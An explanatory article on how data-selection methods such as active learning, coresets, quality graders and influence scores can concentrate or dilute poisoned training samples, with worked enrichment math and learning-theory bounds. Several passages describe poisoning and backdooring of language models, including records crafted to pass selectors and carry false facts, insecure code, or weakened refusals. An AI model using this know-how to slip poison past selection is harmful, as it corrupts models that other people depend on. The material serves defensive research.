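# Robustness of training-data selection methods to poisoned samples

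## How training data is selected and how it is poisoned

Data selection means choosing which of the available examples a model will train on, usually with the help of a program. Developers do this because they tend to have more data than they can afford to label by hand or train on, and because some of the data makes the model worse. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. If outsiders can contribute to the data from which a developer selects, the selection method may discard the poisoned examples, keep them in proportion to their share of the data, or favour them over clean ones.

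The *candidate pool* is all the data open to selection. A *selector* is any rule or model that scores the samples in the pool to determine which are used for training. The *selection budget* is the number or fraction of samples that the selector may keep.

### One sample's route into a model

Suppose an online marketplace trains an image classifier to sort product photographs into allowed, restricted to adult buyers, and banned. A seller uploads a photograph of a folding knife, which joins a pool of several million unlabeled candidates. A selector scores every photograph, and the few thousand with the highest scores go to human annotators, one of whom labels the knife "restricted". The developer adds the photograph and its label to the training set and retrains the classifier. The photograph now has a small effect on how the classifier treats later uploads, while photographs that were not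 selected have no effect.

The seller controlled only the image, not the selector, the label or the training code. An attacker on active learning is usually in the same position. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, assume an attacker who can alter a few newly arriving images before they reach the pool but cannot interfere with the annotators. Outsiders can also tamper with data at the collection stage in other ways. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and *SAGE* (2026) describes how a person who buys an expired domain on such a list gains control of what the dataset's users download from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then supply the labels.

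With language models, selection often comes after labeling. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset of records that each pair an instruction with a response. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the model's owner gathers such records from public datasets, synthetic generators and vendors, scores them all, and fine-tunes on the top scorers. The supplier writes both the instruction and the response, and no annotator labels the record independently afterwards. In the simplest version of the pipeline, the selector is therefore the only check on the supplier's records before training, though production pipelines usually add others.

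### The active learning loop

Active learning trains a model in rounds, with the current model choosing which unlabelled samples people should label next. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the field's premise is that a learning algorithm needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy if it can choose its own data.

*k-Volume* (Tron, Celisse and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in its usual batch form. The developer starts with a pool of $n$ unlabelled samples and a budget of $B$ labels, with $B$ much smaller than $n$. Annotators label a small initial batch, and the developer trains a first model on it. In each round, the current model makes a prediction for every sample left in the pool, and an *acquisition function* turns each prediction into a score. Annotators label the $b$ samples with the best scores, and the developer moves these samples from the pool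 to the training set and retrains the model. The rounds continue until all $B$ labels are used.

This is the pool-based form. Settles contrasts it with a stream-based form, in which samples arrive one at a time and the system must immediately query or discard each one, for instance by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. A poisoned sample then only has to pass the threshold to be selected, rather than outrank the rest of the pool.

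Ideally the developer would pick the $B$ samples whose labels lead to the lowest prediction error. But finding them would require labeling and training on many candidate sets, which the budget doesn't allow. Every acquisition function is therefore a proxy that the developer can compute before the label exists, using the current model, perhaps the rest of the data, and the input, which the outsider controls.

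The most common stand-ins measure the model's uncertainty. Let $p_1, \dots, p_C$ be the probabilities that the current model assigns to the $C$ classes for a sample $x$, and let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the largest and second largest of them. Then

$$\text{least confidence}(x) = 1 - p_{(1)}$$

$$\text{margin}(x) = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

$$\text{entropy}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i$$

Active learning picks the samples with the highest least-confidence score or entropy, or with the smallest margin. Suppose the marketplace's classifier assigns the folding knife probabilities of 0.45 for allowed, 0.40 for restricted and 0.15 for banned. Least confidence is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, the margin is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the entropy is 0.45 × 0.799 + 0.40 × 0.916 + 0.15 × 1.897 ≈ 1.01. The table compares the photograph of the knife with two others.

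| Photograph | Allowed | Restricted | Banned | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding knife | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Bottle with a hidden label | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 | **0.01** | 0.86 |
| Blurred grey box | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.04** |

If only one photograph can be labelled, each score selects a different one. Least confidence depends only on the top class's probability, so it selects the knife. Margin depends on the top two, so it selects the bottle, whose top two classes are nearly tied. Entropy depends on the whole distribution and is highest (ln 3, about 1.10) when all three classes are equally likely, so it selects the grey box. *Uncertainty sampling*, a tutorial for the Python library modAL, gives a similar example in which least confidence and entropy select the same sample and margin selects a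 different one. The three scores always give the same ranking when there are only two classes, but with more classes, a poisoned sample that ranks high on one score need not rank high on another.

The grey box also shows a known weakness of selecting samples by uncertainty. A sample can be uncertain because it lies between two classes that the model should separate better, or because it resembles nothing else in the data. Settles notes that uncertainty-based selection tends to pick these outliers, whose labels do little to improve overall accuracy, and that query-by-committee, which trains several models and picks the samples on which they disagree most, can have the same problem. One remedy is to multiply the uncertainty score by the sample's average similarity to the rest of the pool, which ranks outliers lower.

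### Other families of selector

Diversity methods select samples unlike those already chosen, rather than samples the model is uncertain about. The basic score is the distance from a candidate to its nearest labelled neighbour, $\min_{x'} d(x, x')$. Developers often measure this distance between the features that the current model computes from each sample, as in the coreset score that *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) sets out. A *coreset* is a small subset chosen so that training on it approximates training on the whole dataset. One way to build it is to choose samples so that balls placed around them cover the data. The greedy version keeps adding the sample farthest from everything chosen so far. Tron and colleagues' own method is partly random. It draws each sample with probability proportional to the volume of the smallest ball that holds its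 $k$ nearest neighbours, so it picks samples from sparse regions more often than uniform sampling would. Hybrids are also common. For example, *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) multiplies the distance score by the entropy, which lowers the score of samples on which the model is already confident. All of these rules favour unusual samples, which helps to find rare honest cases, but they don't account for why a sample is unusual.

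Other selectors track how the model's predictions on a sample change during training. They need labels, so developers mostly use them to shrink datasets that are already labelled. A forgetting score counts how often the model gets a sample right and later gets it wrong again. GraNd measures the size of the parameter change that the sample would produce early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) describes EL2N as the distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If an annotator labels the folding knife "allowed", the differences are −0.55, 0.40 and 0.15, and the score is $\sqrt{0.485}$, about 0.70. If the label is "banned", the score rises to about 1.04. Hard samples worth keeping and mislabelled samples can both score high, so the score does not separate them.

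Influence scores estimate how training on a sample would change the model's performance on something the developer cares about. The developer supplies a small set of target examples, and a gradient is computed for each target and each candidate sample. The gradient is the direction in which moving the model's parameters changes the error fastest. If a candidate's gradient points the same way as the targets' gradients, a training step on the candidate should also reduce error on the targets, so the candidate scores high. Ren and colleagues use LESS to represent this family of methods for instruction data. The ranking depends heavily on the target examples, and a sample that scores low for one set may rank first for another.

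For language-model data, selectors more often score quality or difficulty. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups quality scores by the source of their signal. The simplest use fixed rules about length, punctuation, repetition and boilerplate. Others use statistical signals such as perplexity, which measures how poorly an existing language model predicts the text. The newest use a language model as a grader. *DataMan* (2025) trains one to give each document 14 quality ratings, and a developer can then take the top scorers or draw at random with odds that favour them. AlpaGasus and DEITA, two selectors for instruction data, also rely on model-assigned grades. One difficulty score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how hard a response is to predict with and without the instruction, and a record scores high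 when the instruction helps little. None of these scores measures whether a response would make the model safer or whether its supplier is honest.

### What makes a sample poisoned

A *poisoned sample* is one that someone made or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. A *low-value sample* teaches the model little or misleads it, but nobody intended harm. For example, an annotator clicked the wrong button, a scraper saved a page of navigation menus, or a question has no answer. Quality filters are mainly meant to catch low-value samples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that these filters are useful more for removing bad data at scale than for isolating a small, excellent subset.

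Poisoned samples differ from accidental errors in intent, which the samples don't record. If an annotator marks a banned item "allowed", a selector can't tell from that sample whether the annotator was tired or bribed. Across many samples the two tend to differ, because careless errors scatter across classes while an attacker's samples all push the model the same way. A supplier who wants poisoned records accepted can also write them well, and a filter that looks for clumsy text will miss them.

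Poisoning attacks differ first in what the attacker wants. In NIST's taxonomy, an *availability* attack aims to make a model so unreliable on all inputs that people stop using it; some of the earliest poisoning attacks did this to spam filters. A *targeted* attack aims to change the model's output on a few particular inputs and leave the rest alone. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. In the marketplace, a backdoor might make the classifier pass any photograph of banned goods that has a certain small logo in the corner. The attacker must then be able to plant samples in the training data and later put the logo on real listings.

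This scheme fits language models poorly because their outputs are not classes. The payloads in Ren and colleagues' work are refusals of harmless requests, false facts and insecure code, and Li and colleagues study samples that weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Neither "backdoor" nor "general degradation" describes such changes well, because they need no trigger and can affect every user, but they affect only one kind of behaviour and may leave general ability as it was.

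Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned sample's label matches its content. In a *dirty-label* attack, it does not. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that contains a trigger and is labeled "no hate speech", which would make any reader suspicious. In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned sample has the label an honest annotator would give it, so the attacker would instead add the trigger to tweets that really are harmless. This is harder to do, because the model can already learn to predict the label from the content and is less likely to rely on the trigger. According to NIST, clean-label attacks also typically need more poisoned samples. In active learning, attackers are often limited to clean-label attacks because honest people assign the labels after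 selection.

Definitions of "clean" vary slightly. *SAGE* requires only that the attacker leave the original label in place, whereas *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) requires that a human would judge the label correct. A sample can meet the first definition but not the second if the alteration changes what the sample shows. This happens easily with text, where one inserted "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. An open-ended instruction has no single correct response, so the most one can ask is whether a careful reader would find the response acceptable.

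Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data with an unaltered procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training itself. Data selection is directly relevant to data poisoning, but it can do nothing about a training procedure that the attacker controls.

### What an attacker may know

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture and settings. This assumption is usually unrealistic, but researchers make it to test defences against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing about the system, but may be able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, for example knowing the architecture but not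 the parameters, or having data similar to the training data.

These labels are too coarse when a selector chooses the training data, because the attacker may know the model and the selector to different degrees. In the setting Zhi and colleagues call white-box, the attacker can read the current model's parameters just before a selection round but has no access to the original training data, which NIST's definition would include. Ren and colleagues let the supplier score its own records on a faithful copy of the selector, but not see the rest of the pool or learn which records the owner kept. The supplier can therefore rank its own records but has to guess the cutoff for selection. They also consider weaker feedback, including coarse grades and no feedback at all. When interpreting an attack result, it therefore helps to consider separately what the attacker knew about the model, the scoring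 rule and the competing data.

### Measuring what selection does to poison

The *poisoning rate* is the fraction of a dataset that is poisoned. Two measures describe how selection changes it, and neither requires training a model on the selected data. The *survival rate* is the fraction of the pool's poisoned samples that the selector keeps. *Enrichment* is the poisoning rate after selection divided by the rate before:

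$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{poisoned samples kept} \,/\, \text{all samples kept}}{\text{poisoned samples in pool} \,/\, \text{all samples in pool}}$$

If a pool of 10,000 photographs contains 100 poisoned ones, and a selector keeps 1,000 photographs of which 30 are poisoned, the survival rate is 30%. The poisoning rate has risen from 1% to 3%, so enrichment is 3, which is also the survival rate divided by the 10% of the pool that was kept. A selector whose choices were unrelated to poisoning would keep about 10 poisoned photographs, for an enrichment of about 1. Selection concentrates the poison when enrichment is above 1 and dilutes it when enrichment is below 1. The selector in this example removed 70 of the 100 poisoned photographs but still tripled the concentration of poison, so a survival rate means little without the budget.

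Li and colleagues call the survival rate the "poisoning retention rate", and Zhi and colleagues call it the "poisoned selection rate". Zhao and Wressnegger instead report the poisoning rate of the selected subset, which can be used with the starting rate to calculate enrichment.

A poisoned sample may pass the selector and still fail to change the model. The *attack success rate* measures the effect after training as the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker wants. If the tester adds the logo to 500 photographs of banned goods and the marketplace's classifier calls 450 of them "allowed", the rate is 90%. The rate needs a baseline, because a classifier trained on clean data might also call 20 of these photographs "allowed" by mistake. Generated text may not clearly succeed or fail, so Fendley and colleagues allow the success of each output to take any value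 between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score.

Developers do not know the trigger, so they cannot run this test. They can measure accuracy on clean data, but whether this reveals an attack depends on the type of attack. NIST observes that an availability attack is noticeable because it lowers the metrics that developers monitor. A targeted attack that flips one answer in a test set of 10,000 changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the target may not be in the test set at all. A backdoor can have an attack success rate of 100% without reducing accuracy, because no clean test photograph contains the logo that triggers the hidden behaviour. Kirci and Gursoy treat a small effect on clean accuracy as part of what makes a backdoor attack stealthy. Accuracy can be even more misleading if the developer sets aside part of the candidate pool for testing, because some poisoned samples then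 end up in the test set with the labels the attacker wanted, and the backdoored model's predictions on them are counted as correct.

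## What theory says about selection under poisoning

### The enrichment identity

Enrichment follows from two survival rates, one for poisoned samples and one for clean samples. Ren and colleagues derive the relation by counting. Let a fraction $r$ of a pool of $N$ samples be poisoned, and let the selector keep a fraction $S_p$ of the poisoned samples and a fraction $S_c$ of the clean ones. It then keeps $rNS_p$ poisoned samples and $(1-r)NS_c$ clean ones. Together these use up the selection budget, so the budget as a fraction of the pool is

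$$b = r S_p + (1-r) S_c$$

The poisoning rate after selection is $rS_p/b$, and dividing by the original rate $r$ gives the enrichment:

$$E = \frac{S_p}{b} = \frac{S_p}{r S_p + (1-r) S_c}$$

Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 photographs and keeps 1,500 of them ($b$ = 15%), and 1,000 of the 10,000 are poisoned ($r$ = 10%). If it keeps 60% of the poisoned photographs, or 600, then the other 900 it keeps come from the 9,000 clean ones, so $S_c$ is 10%. The poisoning rate rises from 10% to 40%, and $E$ = 0.60/0.15 = 4.

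The shortcut $S_p/S_c$ gives 6 here, but it is accurate only when poison is rare enough to take up little of the budget. Ren and colleagues found that it was off by a median of 22% at poisoning rates of 9–10%.

The identity also limits how large $E$ can be. At most, all the poisoned samples survive selection, so $E$ cannot exceed $1/b$, which is about 6.67 at a 15% budget. In the example, the selector would reach this limit by keeping all 1,000 poisoned photographs and only 500 clean ones. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the selector reached it by keeping all 93 poisoned records among the 223 it selected from a pool of 1,488. If there are more poisoned samples than places in the selected set, the limit is $1/r$ instead, because the set can't be more than 100% poisoned. Active learning often labels a tiny part of the pool, so its limit can be very high. At a budget of 0.1%, rare poison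 could in principle become 1,000 times as concentrated.

Under random selection, $S_p$ and $S_c$ both equal $b$ on average, so the average enrichment is 1. A random draw of 1,500 photographs from the example pool would contain about 150 poisoned ones, usually between 130 and 170.

Enrichment also depends on the initial poison rate. The table varies this rate while keeping the survival rates at 60% and 10%, so the budget also rises, from 10.5% of the pool in the first row to 25% in the last.

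| Poisoning rate before | Enrichment | Poisoning rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 40% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 72% |

An attacker with few samples therefore gets more enrichment per sample, but still ends up with a smaller share of the training data. Keeping a larger fraction of the data usually lowers enrichment, which must reach 1 when the selector keeps everything. Ren and colleagues prove that enrichment never rises with the fraction kept if the ratio of poisoned to clean samples rises steadily with score. Without that condition, enrichment can rise over some ranges, and they saw small increases when the selector kept less than 10% of the data.

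This accounting holds for any selector and any attack, but it can't be used to predict $S_p$, which depends on how the selector scores the attacker's samples.

### Why the top of the score distribution matters

A selector that keeps the top 15% of samples uses their scores only to determine which are above the cutoff, so comparing the average scores of poisoned and clean samples can be misleading.

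Suppose a quality grader's scores for clean records are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A cutoff that keeps the top 15% of clean records is then about 60.4. One supplier's poisoned records average 55 with a standard deviation of 3, so fewer than 4% of them pass, even though their average is higher than that of clean records. Another supplier's records score around 70 half the time and around 30 the other half, so half of them pass, even though their average is also 50.

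Ren and colleagues measure this with a tail statistic, $q_f(b)$, the fraction of poisoned samples that score above the cutoff for the top fraction $b$ of the clean samples. It is 4% for the first supplier and 50% for the second. Ren and colleagues computed $q_f$ at a 15% budget for six combinations of a selector and a type of poison. It was at least 0.596 in the three combinations where selection concentrated the poison and at most 0.008 in the three where selection diluted it.

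The dividing line follows from the identity, which makes that clean separation less surprising. If $q_f$ is above 15%, more than 15% of the poisoned samples pass a cutoff that 15% of the clean samples pass, so mixing the two groups pushes the cutoff up. Fewer than 15% of the clean samples now survive, so more than 15% of the poisoned ones must survive to fill the budget, and enrichment is above 1. By the same argument, enrichment is below 1 when $q_f$ is under 15%. The experiment also shows that none of the six combinations came anywhere near the line, though six is a small number.

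The statistic is useful because it needs only one scoring pass and no training, but it does need examples the developer knows are poisoned. A developer can create examples of a known kind of poison and check whether a selector favours them, but the result may not carry over to an attacker who writes different ones.

### Fewer poisoned samples, but a larger share

If a selector keeps a fraction $b$ of all samples and a fraction $S_p$ of the poisoned ones, it multiplies the number of poisoned samples by $S_p$ and their share of the data by $S_p/b$. The number therefore never rises, but the share often does. For example, suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and a selector keeps 10% of all documents but half of the poisoned ones. The training set then has 125 poisoned documents out of 100,000, so their number has halved while their share has risen fivefold, from 0.025% to 0.125%.

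Whether this selection helped depends on whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data drives the attack, and there is evidence for each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number mattered for backdoors, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different attack, which gives a model a hidden preference, and found that 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

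Ren and colleagues' experiment with false facts also suggests that damage depends more on the share of poisoned records than on their number. A model trained on a full pool of 5,500 records, 500 of them (9%) poisoned, lost 3.4 percentage points on a test of truthfulness, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A model trained on a selected 825 records, about 200 of them (24%) poisoned, lost 6.2 points. In a single run, replacing the selected poisoned records with 200 chosen at random, while keeping the same clean records, did as much damage. This suggests that the selected set did more harm because of its larger share of poisoned records, and not simply because the selector had picked the most potent ones.

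Clean data sometimes also has to exceed a threshold share of the training set before a model memorises it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that below a critical proportion, a language model memorised almost none of them, even after extensive training. If false facts behave similarly, a selector could discard most of them and still raise their share above the threshold, but Gu and colleagues did not test poisoned data.

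The number of times the model sees poisoned documents also depends on the training schedule. If the developer makes one pass through the selected data, the model sees 125 poisoned documents instead of 250. If the developer trains for as many steps as before, the model goes through the smaller dataset ten times and sees poisoned documents 1,250 times, a fivefold increase that matches the increase in their share of the data. This increase would matter if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, an attack needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data.

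Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify a particular test input correctly, no defence trained on $N$ samples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with $N/n$ poisoned samples, a random draw of $n$ samples will contain about one of them. Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate on a given task grows with the dataset, but their share of the dataset stays at about $1/n$.

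If $n$ is 500, a dataset of 50,000 samples could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and a selected subset of 5,000 only about 10. A selector that kept 50 of the 100 poisoned samples would make the data much harder to defend, unless it chose samples that let a model learn from far fewer than 500. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple classification problems, including one where each class is a Gaussian cluster. The conjecture concerns attacks on a single known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cautions that it may overstate the danger from attacks on overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned samples may be unable to affect many inputs at once.

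The conjecture is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found. They trained language models in the ordinary way, whereas the conjecture describes the best possible defence, which could tolerate more poison as the dataset grows.

### How much malicious data any learner can tolerate

Theorists have studied this question since the 1980s in the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning model. A learner succeeds in this model if, with high probability, it produces a classifier with error below a chosen $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the data. In the malicious-noise version, each training example has a probability $\eta$ of coming from an adversary who knows the correct classifier and the learner's internal state, and who can choose both the input and the label.

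Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any learning problem, the tolerable noise rate is below

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10%, this is about 9.1%. The limit applies to every algorithm, with any amount of data and computing time.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose one rule for the marketplace allows folding knives and bans slingshots, another does the reverse, and both allow books. If the first rule is correct, let 10% of the genuine examples of allowed items be knives and 90% be books. An attacker who controls one example in 11 submits slingshots labelled "allowed". The learner then sees 1/11 knives, 1/11 slingshots and 9/11 books. If the second rule is correct, slingshots make up the genuine 10%, the attacker submits knives, and the learner sees the same mixture. The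 attacker does the equivalent with banned items. The learner can only guess between the rules, and a wrong guess misclassifies at least 10% of the genuine allowed items.

Other statements of the limit have a different constant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives it as $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which is nearly twice as high for small errors. In both versions, the tolerable noise is roughly proportional to the error the developer will accept.

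The theorem covers any procedure that turns a pool into a classifier, including one that selects data first. Selection therefore cannot raise the share of poisoned data the pool can tolerate in the worst case. To do better, a selector needs information that the theorem leaves out, such as provenance or a reliable assumption about what clean data look like.

Selection can raise the share of poison above the limit a learner can tolerate. For a target error below 5%, that limit is about 4.8%, so a pool with 2% poison is within it. If selection enriches the poison by a factor of 4, the training set contains 8% poison and exceeds the limit. The comparison is loose, because the clean samples that survive selection no longer follow the original distribution, but a learner trained only on the selected set has lost the clean data that might have outweighed the poison.

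Training on a small random sample can avoid poisoned data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that if a task needs $m$ examples and the noise rate is far below $1/m$, a random sample of $m$ examples probably contains no noise. For example, if one in 10,000 samples in a pool is poisoned, a random draw of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no poisoned samples. A selector with an enrichment of 10 would remove this advantage, since it would pick one poisoned sample on average.

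### An active learner with a guarantee

Reaching the limit in reasonable computing time is harder. Linear separators, for example, classify a sample by which side of a flat boundary it is on. For arbitrary data, Kearns and Li's analysis gives an efficient algorithm for learning them that tolerates noise of only about $\varepsilon/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features and a target error of 10%, that is roughly one sample in 10,000.

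Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, removed the dependence on $d$ by making assumptions about the data. Their algorithm is an active learner, and each round has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled samples from a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 that limits the influence of outliers.
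3. Draw samples with probability proportional to their weights, and request their labels.
4. Fit a new boundary close to the old one, using a loss function scaled to the width of the band.

Each round cuts the error by a constant factor, and the next band is narrower. The first step is a form of uncertainty sampling, since samples near the boundary have the smallest margin. It works because all the boundaries still under consideration classify nearly every sample outside the band the same way, so labeling those samples would add little.

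An attacker can also exploit the band by concentrating poisoned samples inside it. Suppose the band contains 5% of the clean samples, and 1% of the pool is poisoned. If every poisoned sample is in the band, the poisoning rate there is about 17%, which reaches the $1/b$ ceiling on enrichment. By the last round, the band contains only a fraction of the clean data comparable to $\varepsilon$, so the poisoning rate inside it could be on the order of $\eta/\varepsilon$. The algorithm can tolerate this only if the ratio is small.

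It also has to limit the damage per sample. The loss on a misclassified sample grows with its distance from the boundary, so a few mislabelled samples very far away could outweigh many clean ones. Clean samples in the band tend to be close to the current boundary and therefore also fairly close to any similar boundary. The outlier-removal step uses this fact and needs no labels. It looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

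- The average weight is close to 1, so the algorithm discards little data.
- For every boundary similar to the current one, the weighted average of the squared distances stays below a bound that clean data would meet.

Such weights exist, because giving every clean sample a weight of 1 and every poisoned sample 0 would satisfy both conditions. The algorithm can't identify the poisoned samples, but it can efficiently find some set of weights that meets the conditions. A poisoned sample that resembles clean data may keep its full weight. The step guarantees only that the remaining poison cannot distort the loss by much.

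The resulting theorem guarantees that, for some constant $C$, the algorithm finds a separator with error at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability if $\eta < C\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This matches Kearns and Li's limit up to a constant factor, though the theorem doesn't give a value for $C$. The number of labels grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so active learning keeps its main advantage under attack. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) later showed that the same algorithm needs close to the minimum total number of samples.

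The guarantee assumes that a perfect linear separator through the origin exists and that clean inputs follow an *isotropic log-concave* distribution. Isotropic means that the data have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is concave, which rules out separate clusters and heavy tails. A standard Gaussian meets both conditions, but product photographs that form distinct groups probably would not. However, the theorem holds even when the attacker chooses the labels of poisoned samples, which attackers on active learning usually cannot do.

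### What the theory leaves open for deep networks

These guarantees concern the error on clean data, and a backdoor can leave that error unchanged. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore examples that are extremely unlikely under the true distribution, because they add almost nothing to the error. Photographs with an attacker's secret logo are extremely unlikely in this sense, so the guarantees don't cover them.

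Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that under certain conditions, a single poisoned sample is enough to implant a backdoor in these simple models with little effect on clean performance. They did not examine whether an outlier filter would catch it, so the result doesn't show that the sample would survive selection.

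Deep networks also learn their own features. Awasthi and colleagues' outlier test measures distances in fixed coordinates, where the spread of clean data is known. A selector for a deep network often measures distances between learned features instead, and if the network has trained on poison, the attacker has influenced those features too. There is also no comparable proof that each round of active learning improves a deep network, so the samples it is uncertain about may not be the most useful ones to train on.

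Feature learning can also make a backdoor easier to implant. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron trained on two Gaussian clusters and calculated how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoning rate $r$. The required strength is proportional to $r^{-1/2}$ in a linear model, but to $r^{-1/4}$ when the neuron can adapt a feature to the data. If a filter cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the one that learns a feature. In both cases, clean accuracy changes too little to reveal the attack at low poisoning rates. In experiments with neural networks on three small image datasets, feature learning also lowered the required trigger strength at every poisoning rate tested.

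For large models, the available guarantees mostly concern the selected data. The enrichment identity is exact, and Ren and colleagues' two-selector defence has a proof about which records it can admit. Neither result bounds how a deep network will behave after training on the selected records.

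## Experiments on model quality when no one attacks

Most experiments on data selection involve no attacker. Researchers take a pool with ordinary defects, such as mislabelled, unanswerable or irrelevant samples, and compare a model trained on a selector's choices with one trained on the same number of samples chosen at random. The results also matter for security, because if a selector does no better than random choice on unpoisoned data, developers have no reason to accept the risk that it will pick poisoned samples more often than random choice would.

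### Active learning and unlearnable questions

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning strategies on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. The tests used five models and four datasets. Two of the pools were small, with 4,000 questions about food and 5,000 about sports. The other two, VQA-2 and GQA, had 400,000 and 900,000 questions. Each run started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool and added another 10% per round.

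No strategy reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. A larger starting set did not help much either. When a model began with half of VQA-2, labels for the other half raised its accuracy by only 2%, which suggested that the problem was in the data.

To investigate, the researchers used Dataset Maps, which chart how easily a model learns each sample. They trained a model on the whole labelled pool for $E$ epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the probability $p_e$ that it gave the correct answer in each epoch. Each sample then has a mean confidence and a variability:

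$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \mu)^2}$$

Suppose the marketplace's classifier gives the correct label for the folding knife probabilities of 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.90 over four epochs. The knife's confidence is 0.70, and its variability is 0.20 because the model is learning it. For the bottle with the hidden label, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.47. Its confidence is 0.47, and its variability is 0.01 because the photograph lacks the information the model needs.

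In the question-answering datasets, 25–30% of samples had low confidence and low variability. Labelling errors, which earlier work had given as the cause of such samples, were rare. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 random hard-to-learn samples from VQA-2 and GQA and found that all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. In VQA-2, the questions required the model to read text in the image or to know facts from outside it. In GQA, they had several valid answers or needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers call these samples *collective outliers* because they cluster together and differ from the rest of the data as a group, though each one may not stand out individually.

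Active learning picked many hard samples, those with a confidence below 0.25, in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. Random selection took samples of each difficulty in proportion to their share of the pool.

### Why uncertainty does not identify useful samples

An uncertainty-based acquisition function uses only the model's current prediction. In the earlier example, the margin score ranked the bottle ahead of the knife, even though a label for the knife would help with other knives and a label for the bottle would not help with other bottles. The predicted probabilities don't show this difference, which appears only after annotators have labelled the samples and the model has trained on them.

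The problem can also persist from round to round. Once the model has trained on a few labelled knives, it becomes confident about the others and they drop down the ranking, but the bottles stay near the top however many the annotators label.

Query-by-committee and other disagreement methods also favour collective outliers. Coreset methods pick them because they look different from the labelled data, and they keep looking different because the model never learns useful features for them. Weighting uncertainty by similarity to the rest of the pool, the usual remedy for isolated outliers, would probably not help much, because collective outliers have many similar neighbours.

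To test whether these samples caused the failure, Karamcheti and colleagues ranked the pool by $\mu \times \sigma$ and removed the samples with the lowest products. When they removed half the pool, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still when they removed 10%.

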